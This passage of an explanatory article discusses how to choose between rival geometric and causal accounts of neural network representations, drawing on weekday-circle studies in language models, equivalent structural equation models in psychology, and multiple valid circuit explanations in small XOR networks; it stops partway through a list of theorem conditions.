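# Choosing between rival geometric accounts of a neural network's representations when several fit equally well

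## What it means for a geometry to fit a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of their work concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. The network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Anyone who runs an open model can print all of its activations, but it is harder to tell what they represent.

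Many of the proposed answers are geometric. Treat each activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, collect the points for every value of some concept, such as the seven days of the week, and look for a shape. A geometric hypothesis states the shape as a function g that takes a value v to a point g(v) in activation space. The usual candidates are these:

- A line: g(v) = a + v·b, so equal steps in the value move the activation equal distances along one direction b.
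- A circle: the value sets an angle, and the last value comes round next to the first.
- A helix: a circle that also climbs steadily along an axis, a shape that some researchers propose for numbers.
- A polytope: a flat-sided figure, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, with one corner for each category.
- A manifold: any smooth curve or surface, with lines, circles and helices as special cases.

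*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that no accepted theory predicts which of these to expect. A good fit doesn't settle the question quickly either. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted cones, balls and "capsules" (cones cut off at an inner and an outer radius) to the same concepts. All three captured a comparable share of new examples, although the capsules excluded examples of other concepts better.

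The line has had the most attention. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into the claims that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a few such features at a time. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have seriously weakened the case for the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because one good example supports it and no failure counts against it. A feature represented as a circle is a counterexample only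 to the one-dimensional claim, because the circle still lies in a plane.

### Reading activations and changing them

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the shape of a cloud of activations without using labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two or three of these directions gives a picture of the cloud. The network may not use the directions along which its activations vary most.

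A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, that researchers train on labeled examples to predict a concept's value. For a numerical value they commonly report R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. The score can depend heavily on how the researcher codes the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted stones into black and white were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. The black-and-white result on its own would have looked like evidence for a nonlinear code.

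PCA and probes also make different assumptions about the space. Invertible linear maps preserve lines and planes but generally not angles or lengths. A plain linear probe can absorb such a map in its weights, whereas PCA may pick out different directions, because it ranks them by variance, which depends on lengths. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that "linear representation" covers a family of claims that differ over which changes to the activations matter.

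Both methods only observe. Activation patching intervenes. Take a clean prompt, "Two days from Monday is", and a corrupted one, "Two days from Friday is". Run the network on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite part of one activation with its value from the clean run, and see how far the answer moves from Sunday back to Wednesday. The usual yardstick is the logit difference: the raw score that the network gives to "Wednesday" minus the raw score that it gives to "Sunday". Recovery puts this on a common scale, as in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026):

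recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75 percent. A patch that does nothing scores 0 percent and one that restores the clean behavior scores 100 percent, though values outside that range can occur. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they suffice for the behavior, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring probabilities instead of logit differences changed which token positions looked important.

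A researcher can test a shape by patching in a fitted point g(v) instead of an activation from another run. If the network then behaves as though the concept had the value v, the fitted point contained enough information for the later layers to produce that behavior.

Often nobody knows in advance which part of the activation to overwrite. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns it. The researcher writes down a hypothetical algorithm with named variables, for instance "take the starting month, add the offset, report the result". With the network's own weights frozen, an optimizer then searches for a k-dimensional subspace in which swapping activations has the effect that swapping the variable would have in the algorithm. If the columns of a matrix R span that subspace at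 right angles to one another, the patched activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o comes from the original prompt and h_c from the other one. The patch replaces everything inside the subspace and keeps everything outside it. An alignment map is the function that says which part of the activation stands for which variable; here R supplies it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In an example from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the network answer December. Swaps of the starting month in Llama-3.1-8B, made just before one component of layer 18, reached more than 95 percent accuracy. High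 accuracy locates a variable but doesn't determine its shape. For weekdays, the paper's best subspace had eight dimensions, which is enough for either a circle, which needs two, or seven equidistant points, which need six.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a circular representation, and they show how little a circle in a plot can mean. Average the activations for each day to get seven vectors, a₁ for Monday through a₇ for Sunday. With thousands of entries in each, the seven will almost certainly be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. Now choose seven targets in the plane, c_k = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), which are the corners of a regular heptagon. Put the activations in the columns of a matrix A and the targets in the columns of a matrix C, and define

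P = C(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The inverse exists because the seven vectors are linearly independent, and multiplying out gives PA = C. So for any seven linearly independent vectors, a linear projection places the seven days exactly on a circle, with an R-squared of 1.

This fit does not depend on the actual order of the days. Shuffling the columns of C gives a different P, which puts the days on an equally perfect circle in the wrong order. Seven items have 360 cyclic orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same order, and a linear probe can fit every one of them. In the extreme case, each day has a value of 1 on its own coordinate and 0 on the other six. All pairs of days are then √2 apart, so this arrangement, called a simplex, has no cyclic order, but a linear projection can still place the days on a perfect circle.

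Engels and colleagues therefore needed more than a projection. They began without weekday labels, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and ran PCA on the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group responded to days of the week, and its second and third components placed them around a circle in calendar order. This result removes most of the freedom in the derivation above. A simplex spreads equally in all six of its dimensions, so PCA would not single out a plane, and a random plane that happened to show a ring would put the days in calendar order about once in 360 tries. The researchers looked through many groups and several pairs of components, which makes a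 chance match more likely. But the months also came out in calendar order, which is one of about 20 million possible cyclic orders for twelve items.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for the shortest closed tour through the averages for the seven days of the week, using the full activation space without projection. For each curve they fitted, the shortest tour visited the days in calendar order. If the points were equidistant, all 360 tours would be equally long.

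Engels and colleagues also devised statistical tests of whether a two-dimensional feature is "irreducible". They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The simplex is reducible in the second sense, because it has one switch per day and no two are ever on at once. The weekday group scored as less reducible than typical groups. This result supports a ring less than it seems to, because they ran the tests on planes, and a simplex projected onto a plane as a heptagon has its seven points in exactly the same places as a true ring.

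Their interventions are stronger evidence. They trained a circular probe on the five largest principal components of the activations at the day's token. Limiting the probe to five components reduces overfitting, but if the seven days' average activations were equidistant, a circle with the days in random order would still reach an R-squared of five sixths on average. Then, in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they replaced the activation with an overall average plus the circle's point for a different day, discarding everything else in the activation. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect on the answer as substituting the entire activation from a prompt with that day.

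A simplex would also have passed this test in part. If later layers simply read each day off its own coordinate, a patch confined to the circle's plane would set two of the six dimensions in which the days differ and produce, on average, a third of the full change in logit difference. The observed effect was much closer to the full change, so the experiment favors a two-dimensional code, unless later layers turn a partial shift into a complete one. It also helps that the plane the autoencoder found without labels at layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as the trained probe at that layer, and still worked at layer 6, where the layer 8 probe had no effect.

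To examine the space between the days, Engels and colleagues plotted phrases such as "very late on Monday" and saw the points shift toward Tuesday, which suggested a continuous ring of time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along this curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the network's output distributions, measured along a similar curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. When they moved the activation along the curve, probability shifted from one day to the next in order.

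Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but concluded that the network holds seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The shifts for time of day were real but at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" produced similarly small shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the network predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation round the curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and fast in between. They interpret the steps cautiously because weekday words among the possible outputs account for a good part of the pattern. The steps also weaken the argument against the simplex a little, because a network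 that behaves this way may well turn partial shifts into complete ones. The calendar order of the shortest tour does not depend on any of these results.

A network may contain the circle without calculating with it. GPT-2 has the circle, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday problems correctly, about what guessing would give. Feucht and colleagues found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B at the token that names the day or month, but not where the network combines that day or month with the offset. There the network does ordinary base-10 addition, so August plus six gives 14, which later layers turn into February. The weekday results were messier. The same neurons mattered, but the researchers could not fully explain the internal numbering. The patching experiments of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this, because they show that the network can read the day from the circle but leave open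 how it gets from that day to the answer.

### The same problem in survey data

Structural equation modeling is a statistical method, used heavily in psychology, for testing claims about latent variables, which are things nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Researchers observe a latent variable's supposed effects, such as the scores on six tests, and write an equation for each score: xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ, where f is the latent ability, the loading λᵢ is the strength of its influence on test i, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to that test. Further equations can link latent variables to one another. The loadings and the variances of the eᵢ are free parameters, which the software estimates from the data.

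The equations imply a covariance matrix, a table of how much each score varies and how far each pair of scores varies together. With the variance of f set to 1, the implied covariance of tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ, and the implied variance of test i is λᵢ² plus the variance of eᵢ. Fitting the model means choosing parameters that bring the implied table close to the observed one, and fit indices summarize the remaining gap. Six tests give 21 distinct entries, and the model has 12 free parameters (six loadings and six error variances). The difference, 9, is the model's degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent ways the data could have failed to fit it. A model with no degrees of freedom can typically reproduce any table, so its good fit is no evidence for it. The same is true of the weekday projection, which has 14 target coordinates and thousands of adjustable weights for each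 row of P.

Rival models can be related in three ways. The first is equivalence, where the models fit every possible data set of a given kind equally well. For example, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" are equivalent if the only data are the covariance matrix of the two variables. Geometric descriptions of a network can also be exactly equivalent. Attention, which moves information between positions in a language model, compares "query" and "key" vectors by multiplying them. Yao and colleagues note that one can stretch all the queries and apply the matching inverse to the keys without changing anything the network computes. This can turn a circle among the queries into an ellipse, so no experiment on the network's outputs could show that the circle was the real shape.

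Two models are nested when one is a special case of the other. A circle, for example, is a helix whose climb is fixed at zero. The larger model can never do worse than the smaller one on the data used for fitting, so the question is whether the improvement justifies the extra parameter.

Other rivals are distinct but fit about equally well. The smooth ring and the seven discrete states are one such pair, although they fit identically on the seven day averages alone, since both include every point. They differ only in what happens between those points, and Gupta and colleagues could put an activation there and watch the output. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a network exactly, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy. A psychologist, for example, cannot set a respondent's anxiety halfway between two values.

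## Structural equation models that fit the same data identically

Equivalent models fit any data equally well, so a larger sample doesn't help to choose between them. *Equivalent Models in Covariance Structure Analysis* (Luijben, 1991) defines two structural equation models as equivalent when each setting of one model's parameters corresponds one-to-one to a setting of the other's that implies the same covariance matrix.

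### Sleep, mood and exercise

Suppose a survey measures how well people sleep (X), their mood (Y) and how much they exercise (Z), with each variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. X and Y correlate at 0.6, and Y and Z at 0.5. One explanation is a chain in which sleep affects mood and mood affects exercise:

Y = 0.6X + e_Y

Z = 0.5Y + e_Z

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 0.3X + 0.5e_Y + e_Z, so X and Z should correlate at 0.30. The chain could also run backward, from exercise through mood to sleep, with Y = 0.5Z + e_Y and X = 0.6Y + e_X. Substitution again gives a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Or mood could affect both sleep and exercise, with X = 0.6Y + e_X and Z = 0.5Y + e_Z. The covariance of X and Z is then 0.6 × 0.5 times the variance of Y, which is also 0.30.

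Each of these models has one degree of freedom: six distinct entries in the covariance matrix minus two coefficients and three variances. All three therefore make the same testable claim, that the correlation between X and Z is the product of the other two correlations, which means that sleep and exercise are unrelated among people in the same mood. If the survey finds a correlation of 0.30 between sleep and exercise, all three models fit perfectly, and if it finds 0.45, all three miss by the same amount. *Shame for disrespecting evidence*, a critique of how researchers test these models, calls such models "fit-equivalent but causally-different". If the chain from sleep to exercise is true, the reverse chain is wrong but still fits perfectly.

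The survey can rule out some arrangements. If sleep and exercise both affected mood and had no other connection, they would be uncorrelated, so a correlation of 0.30 in a large sample would be strong evidence against that arrangement. When the e terms are not normally distributed, features of the data other than covariances can sometimes indicate the direction of an arrow.

An experiment can do more. Chen and Pearl, in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, represent the act of setting a variable by deleting the equation that normally determines it and putting a constant in its place. The other equations stay as they were. So if an experimenter raises everybody's mood by one standard deviation, whatever mood affects will move and whatever affects mood will not:

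| Model | Correlation of X and Z | Change in X when Y rises by 1 | Change in Z when Y rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.30 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Z → Y → X | 0.30 | +0.6 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.30 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which models an experiment can tell apart depends on which variable the experimenter changes. If sleep affects mood and mood affects exercise, raising sleep by one standard deviation would raise mood by 0.6 standard deviations and exercise by 0.3. If the chain runs the other way, or if mood affects both sleep and exercise, raising sleep would change neither mood nor exercise, so this experiment could not tell those two models apart.

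Even an experiment that raises mood cannot rule out every rival model. Suppose that something unmeasured, such as stress, affects both sleep and mood, that sleep has no effect on mood, and that mood affects exercise. This model implies the same three correlations as the chain from sleep through mood to exercise, and both models predict that raising mood changes exercise by 0.5 and leaves sleep unchanged. Separating them requires changing sleep and checking whether mood changes. Similarly, activation patching at one place in a network separates only hypotheses that predict different effects from that patch.

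### Rotating factors

The survey models differ in the arrows between measured variables. Rival factor analysis models differ in what the latent variables are, so choosing between them is more like choosing a geometry.

Take a battery of verbal and spatial tests whose scores depend on two latent factors. Write the loadings as a matrix Λ, with one row per test and one column per factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the implied covariance matrix is

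Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Θ

where Θ holds the variances specific to each test. Now rotate the factors, which means multiplying Λ by a matrix T with TTᵀ = I. Then (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, and Σ hasn't changed. There is one such solution for every angle of rotation, so there are infinitely many. If the factors may correlate, any invertible T will do, provided that the covariances of the factors change to compensate.

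Here are three sets of loadings for the same tests:

| Account | Loadings of verbal tests | Loadings of spatial tests | Correlation of the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abilities, and every test draws on both | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0 |
| General ability, plus a leaning toward words or shapes | 0.71 and 0.42 | 0.71 and −0.42 | 0 |
| Two abilities, and every test draws on one | 0.82 and 0 | 0 and 0.82 | 0.47 |

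All of them imply, up to rounding, a correlation of 0.68 between two tests of the same type and 0.32 between a verbal and a spatial test. A psychologist who believes in general intelligence and one who believes in separate abilities could both point to a perfect fit. Fixing some loadings at zero in advance, as in the bottom row, stops the software from rotating the solution. But the good fit of the model with those zeros doesn't show that each test draws on only one ability, since the accounts without zeros fit just as well.

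Interventions help less here than they did with mood. A course might raise the average verbal score by 0.8 and the average spatial score by 0.2. On the account in the top row, the course improved one ability and left the other unchanged. On the account with general ability, it improved general ability and also shifted the leaning toward words. Both descriptions match the results exactly. The accounts differ only in which changes are likely to happen separately. To learn that, a researcher would have to look at many courses, or at whatever produces the abilities.

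Distributed alignment search has the same problem. Its patch depends on the matrix R only through the product RRᵀ, and replacing R with RT, where T rotates the axes inside the subspace, does not change this product. Every such rotation therefore gives the same patched activation, so a swap of the whole subspace, however accurate, cannot show which axes the network uses, if it uses any. To find out, a researcher would have to swap one direction inside the subspace at a time.

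Some equivalent models differ only in their units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so nobody needs to choose between them. In one of Luijben's examples, one model sets a factor's variance to 1 and estimates both loadings, while the other sets one loading to 1 and estimates the variance.

### How to find a model's equivalents

In 1986 Stelzl published four rules for changing a path diagram without changing its fit. They covered recursive models, which have no causal loops. In 1990 Lee and Hershberger simplified them into a single "replacing rule" and extended it to models with loops. Under this rule, a researcher can reverse an arrow, replace it with a correlation between the two variables' error terms, or replace such a correlation with an arrow. The main condition, in the version that Chen and Pearl discuss, is that the two variables share all their other causes.

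In the chain X → Y → Z, neither X nor Y has any other cause, so the rule permits reversing the arrow between them. This gives X ← Y → Z, the model in which mood affects both. The arrow from Y to Z in that model also meets the condition, and reversing it gives the backward chain, X ← Y ← Z. In the original chain, though, the rule forbids reversing the arrow from Y to Z, because X is a direct cause of Y but not of Z. Reversing it anyway would produce X → Y ← Z, which implies a different correlation.

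The rule can replace a model with one that makes different predictions about the data. Chen and Pearl repeat a counterexample of Pearl's with four variables. Z affects both X and Y, X affects Y, and the error terms of X and W are correlated. X and Y have the same other cause, Z, so the rule allows a researcher to replace the effect of X on Y with a correlation between their error terms. In the original model, W and Y are correlated because W is correlated with X, which affects Y. After the replacement, W and Y are uncorrelated. According to Chen and Pearl, most of the literature on structural equation modeling still uses the rule.

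Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two models without loops or correlated errors, and with normally distributed variables, are equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. The two chains and the model with mood as the common cause connect the same pairs and have no v-structure, whereas X → Y ← Z has one. If models include correlated errors, equivalence still requires that the same correlations vanish when other variables are held constant, but this no longer guarantees equivalence. Chen and Pearl know of no complete test for such models.

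Diagrams also become hard to compare when models are large or differ a lot in form. Bentler and Satorra (2010), in *Testing Model Nesting and Equivalence*, therefore proposed a numerical test that needs only two ordinary runs of the software:

1. Fit the model with more degrees of freedom to the sample, and save the covariance matrix that the fitted model implies. If the models have equal degrees of freedom, start with either.
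2. Fit the other model to the saved matrix, as if the matrix were data.
3. Look at the remaining misfit. If it is practically zero (they suggest less than 0.001), the models are equivalent when their degrees of freedom are equal, and otherwise the model from step 1 is nested in the other. If the misfit is larger, they are neither.

Suppose the survey had found a correlation of 0.34 between sleep and exercise. The chain X → Y → Z would fit slightly badly, because its implied correlations would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30. The model with mood as the common cause reproduces those three numbers exactly and also has one degree of freedom, so the two models are equivalent by the test. X → Y ← Z cannot produce the 0.30. Its misfit to the chain's implied matrix, by the standard maximum likelihood measure, is −ln(1 − 0.30²), or about 0.094.

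The test can show whether one model is nested in another when their diagrams are misleading. Bentler and Satorra compared two models in which the arrow between the same pair of variables pointed in opposite directions, so neither seemed to be a special case of the other. The misfit was 0.00000, which meant the more restricted model was nested in the other. Against another candidate, the same model's misfit was 0.224. They also applied the test to comparative fit indices, which score a model by its improvement over a baseline and make sense only if the baseline is nested in the model. In one published example, the usual baseline of uncorrelated variables was not nested in the model.

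Because the test uses only one matrix, it can wrongly indicate that two models are equivalent. Bentler and Satorra give the example of two non-equivalent models for a pair of variables, one fixing the variance of the first variable at 1 and the other fixing the variance of the second at 1. If both sample variances happened to be exactly 1, each model would reproduce the other's matrix. The chance of this is effectively zero with randomly drawn data, and a cautious researcher can repeat the test with several random matrices. The test also works before there are any data, because random parameter values in the more restricted model will produce a matrix for step 2.

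Luijben deals with a narrower but very common situation, in which a model fits badly and the researcher wants to free one more parameter. The software prints a modification index for each candidate, which estimates how much freeing it would reduce chi-square, a standard measure of misfit. Sometimes two candidates have the same index. Equal indices are necessary, but not sufficient, for the two models that result from freeing them to be equivalent.

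His counterexample has one factor and two observed variables, with equal loadings λ and no error in the second variable. Two changes to this model, letting the loadings differ and letting the second variable have error, always get the same modification index. If the loadings differ, the model can reproduce any covariance matrix. If the second variable has error instead, the loadings stay equal and the implied covariance is λ², which cannot be negative, so the model cannot reproduce the data when the variables are negatively related.

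Luijben's own condition uses a model with both parameters free, and the matrix of derivatives of every implied covariance with respect to every free parameter. If this matrix has less than full rank, some combination of small parameter changes leaves all the covariances unchanged. Under certain regularity assumptions, the two enlarged models are then locally equivalent, meaning equivalent for parameter values near the fitted ones. Freeing either parameter gives the same estimated improvement in fit, and freeing both gives no more. For example, if a model of the survey had no link between sleep and mood, an arrow in either direction would account for the correlation of 0.6, and adding the second arrow would not improve the fit.

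### What published studies did about it

For a long time researchers rarely mentioned the problem. For *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology*, Breckler (1990) read 72 articles from four journals of personality and social psychology, published between 1977 and 1987. Only one acknowledged a specific equivalent model. Of the 44 articles with data from a single point in time, 11 still drew causal conclusions.

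Breckler's main example is a 1979 analysis by Bagozzi and Burnkrant, who modeled feelings and beliefs about something as two correlated causes of behavior. Their model fit well, but at least 26 others fit identically. The three latent variables form three connected pairs, and each connection can be an arrow in either direction or a correlation. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 models, including the published one. Four fully connected variables would give 729, though some of those models contain loops.

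Most of the 26 have no particular theory behind them, but Breckler picked out two that do. In one, behavior causes feelings and beliefs, as in Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from what they have done. The other is the classic "tripartite" view, in which feelings, beliefs and behavior are correlated components of an attitude and none causes another.

He also suggested that the individual estimates might favor the two alternatives as more parsimonious, because every relation in them was reliably different from zero, while the path from beliefs to behavior in the published model was not. This argument is weak because that path measures what beliefs add once feelings are taken into account, and the alternatives contain no such quantity, so the estimates don't conflict. And if parsimony is the standard, dropping the unreliable path would make the published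 model simpler than either alternative.

MacCallum, Wegener and colleagues (1993), in *The Problem of Equivalent Models in Applications of Covariance Structure Analysis*, extended the audit to 53 published applications. They found that equivalent models routinely existed, often in large numbers, and that almost all researchers ignored them. They examined three of the applications in detail and found equivalent models that offered meaningful alternative explanations of the same data. Bentler and Satorra recount that MacCallum and colleagues also presented three equivalents of a 1988 educational psychology model by Meece, Blumenfeld and Hoyle.

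Researchers were slow to act on the warnings. *The Presence of Equivalent Models in Strategic Management Research* (Henley, Shook and Peterson, 2006) examined 109 studies of business strategy and found that equivalent models were a cause for concern in most of them.

Physics education research was in a similar position in 2024. Researchers there study "physics identity", which has three measured parts: whether students feel that others recognize them as physics people, believe they can do physics, and are interested in it. Interviews with students inspired a model in which recognition drives the other two. The model fits the data, but so do statistically equivalent models with different causal orders. Many studies using the method still did not discuss such alternatives, and nobody in the field had investigated how to tell them apart. The order matters in practice because acknowledging students'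 work could raise their confidence if recognition comes first, but may do little if confidence does. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning some classes to instructors who make a point of acknowledging students.

### Choosing between equivalent models

All the remedies use information other than the fit. The easiest to use is time order, because a cause cannot come after its effect. A characteristic that people acquired in childhood, for example, can't be the result of their current mood. But measuring one variable before another is weaker evidence than it looks. Breckler discusses a study that measured two predictors of aggression several days before the aggression itself. He argues that the delay did not make most of the 26 equivalent models implausible, and that the reversed model might have fitted if the data had been collected in the opposite order. Attitudes and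 habits last for years, so a questionnaire given on Monday may measure the effects of behavior from long before.

The order of events is much clearer in a neural network. Layer 20 cannot affect layer 10 during a single pass, which rules out many of the reversed arrows that are a problem in psychology. Layer order cannot distinguish between rotations of a subspace, because all the axes belong to the same layer at the same moment.

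Theory can also rule out an equivalent model, as Breckler accepts, but researchers usually run a study because of a theory that favors one of the models. Supporters of three different theories of attitudes would each see Bagozzi and Burnkrant's data as support for their own theory.

Experiments are the strongest remedy when they are possible, as the mood example shows. When they are not, adding a variable with a known place in the causal order can sometimes help tell the models apart. Suppose a gene variant G affects X and correlates with it at 0.3, and X and Y correlate at 0.6. If X causes Y, then G and Y should correlate at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If Y causes X, they should not correlate at all. Nothing measured in a survey can change a person's genes, so neither X nor Y can cause G. The comparison assumes that G can affect Y only through X. *Interrogating causal pathways linking genetic variants,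 small molecule metabolites, and circulating lipids* lists ten possible path models for a gene variant, a metabolite and a blood lipid. Three of them had zero degrees of freedom and were equivalent, so the data could not separate them, and the researchers tested only the other seven.

The best time to list the equivalent models is before collecting the data, when the researcher can still add a measurement or experimental condition that would distinguish them. Afterward it is usually too late to do more than mention the alternatives. Breckler asked authors to make every effort to identify equivalent models and to discuss whether they are plausible, and he wanted editors and reviewers to look out for them as well.

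Most equivalent models are silly, as critics of this argument often point out. The rules for generating them are mechanical, so a list of 26 will include arrows that no psychologist would defend, and a large count is not alarming by itself. But the plausible alternatives in Breckler's example came from established theories, and the detailed reanalyses by MacCallum and colleagues also found alternatives worth taking seriously. When a researcher rejects an equivalent model as implausible, that judgment alone decides between the two models, because they fit the data equally well.

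A favored model can still have close rivals after its exact equivalents are set aside. Breckler also examined Fredricks and Dossett's 1983 model of class attendance, in which students' attitudes affect their intentions, which directly affect whether they attend. When he swapped attitudes and intentions, the new model was not equivalent to the original, but it fit almost as well. Chi-square rose from 55.6 to 56.3, with 36 degrees of freedom in both models.

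## Small and untrained networks that admit many explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to test nearly every candidate explanation, and large numbers of candidates passed perfectly. This happened even though researchers can record and change every activation in a neural network, which gives them more ways to distinguish rival explanations than they have with equivalent models of survey data.

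### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network clearly computes XOR, but there are many ways to do so. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (an OR gate) and that the inputs are not both 1 (a NAND gate).

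Some researchers begin the search for an explanation with a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that produces the behavior on its own. Méloux and colleagues went through the possible circuits and kept those that made no errors with the rest of the network deleted. They then interpreted each circuit by giving every neuron a logic gate and a cutoff that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. They counted an interpretation as valid if, for every input, applying each neuron's gate to the 0s and 1s of the neurons feeding into it gave that neuron's own 0 or 1.

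Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its variables. For this approach, Méloux and colleagues required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, meaning that no swap could fail.

The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, the researchers tried only two, and both fit perfectly, with 159 possible placements in the network between them. In another XOR network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas for XOR that a network of that depth could implement. Four passed, with 12 placements between them, so the swaps ruled out most candidates. Consistency was a much weaker filter, since the same network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 valid interpretations.

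These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, but these use only six ways of dividing the activations into 0s and 1s, each repeated four times with different gate names. In one pair of interpretations, every neuron has the same 0 or 1 for every input, but the output gate is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the two neurons feeding into it. The two gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens when the circuit runs normally. An experimenter could force both neurons to their 0 values to see which gate is right.

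Some of the variety also comes from the requirement that every variable have two values. One neuron in the list counts as NAND with a cutoff at −0.003 and as NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) with a cutoff at 0.321. Both cutoffs can work only if the activation is low when both inputs are 1, in between when only one is, and high when neither is. A more natural description would be a line, with the activation falling as the number of 1s rises, but the search allowed only two-valued variables.

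Two of the four successful formulas are also the same account in different notation. "At least one but not both" and "not (both or neither)" use the same neurons, with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate gates swapped. Removing such duplicates still leaves real disagreements. "At least one but not both" passes with its OR gate in either of two neurons, and the other two successful formulas have four intermediate gates instead of two.

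Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 while raising the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the problem can arise without training.

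It is less clear how far these results carry over to networks that people use. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This shows that the problem persists with realistic data, but those layers had only three neurons each, so it is weaker evidence about larger networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on pretrained language models from three families, covering every subset of the small groups of neurons that a typical demonstration would present. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

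### Matching a network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues placed variables in particular neurons. Distributed alignment search allows more freedom, because it first rotates the activation and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. The rotation is a linear alignment map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. It could be any invertible function φ that turns an activation into an equally long list of new coordinates. A swap then has three steps:

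1. Compute φ(h_o) for the original prompt and φ(h_c) for the other one.
2. Copy the coordinates that stand for the chosen variable from φ(h_c) into φ(h_o).
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the mixed list and let the network continue from the resulting activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on φ, some map gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

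- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

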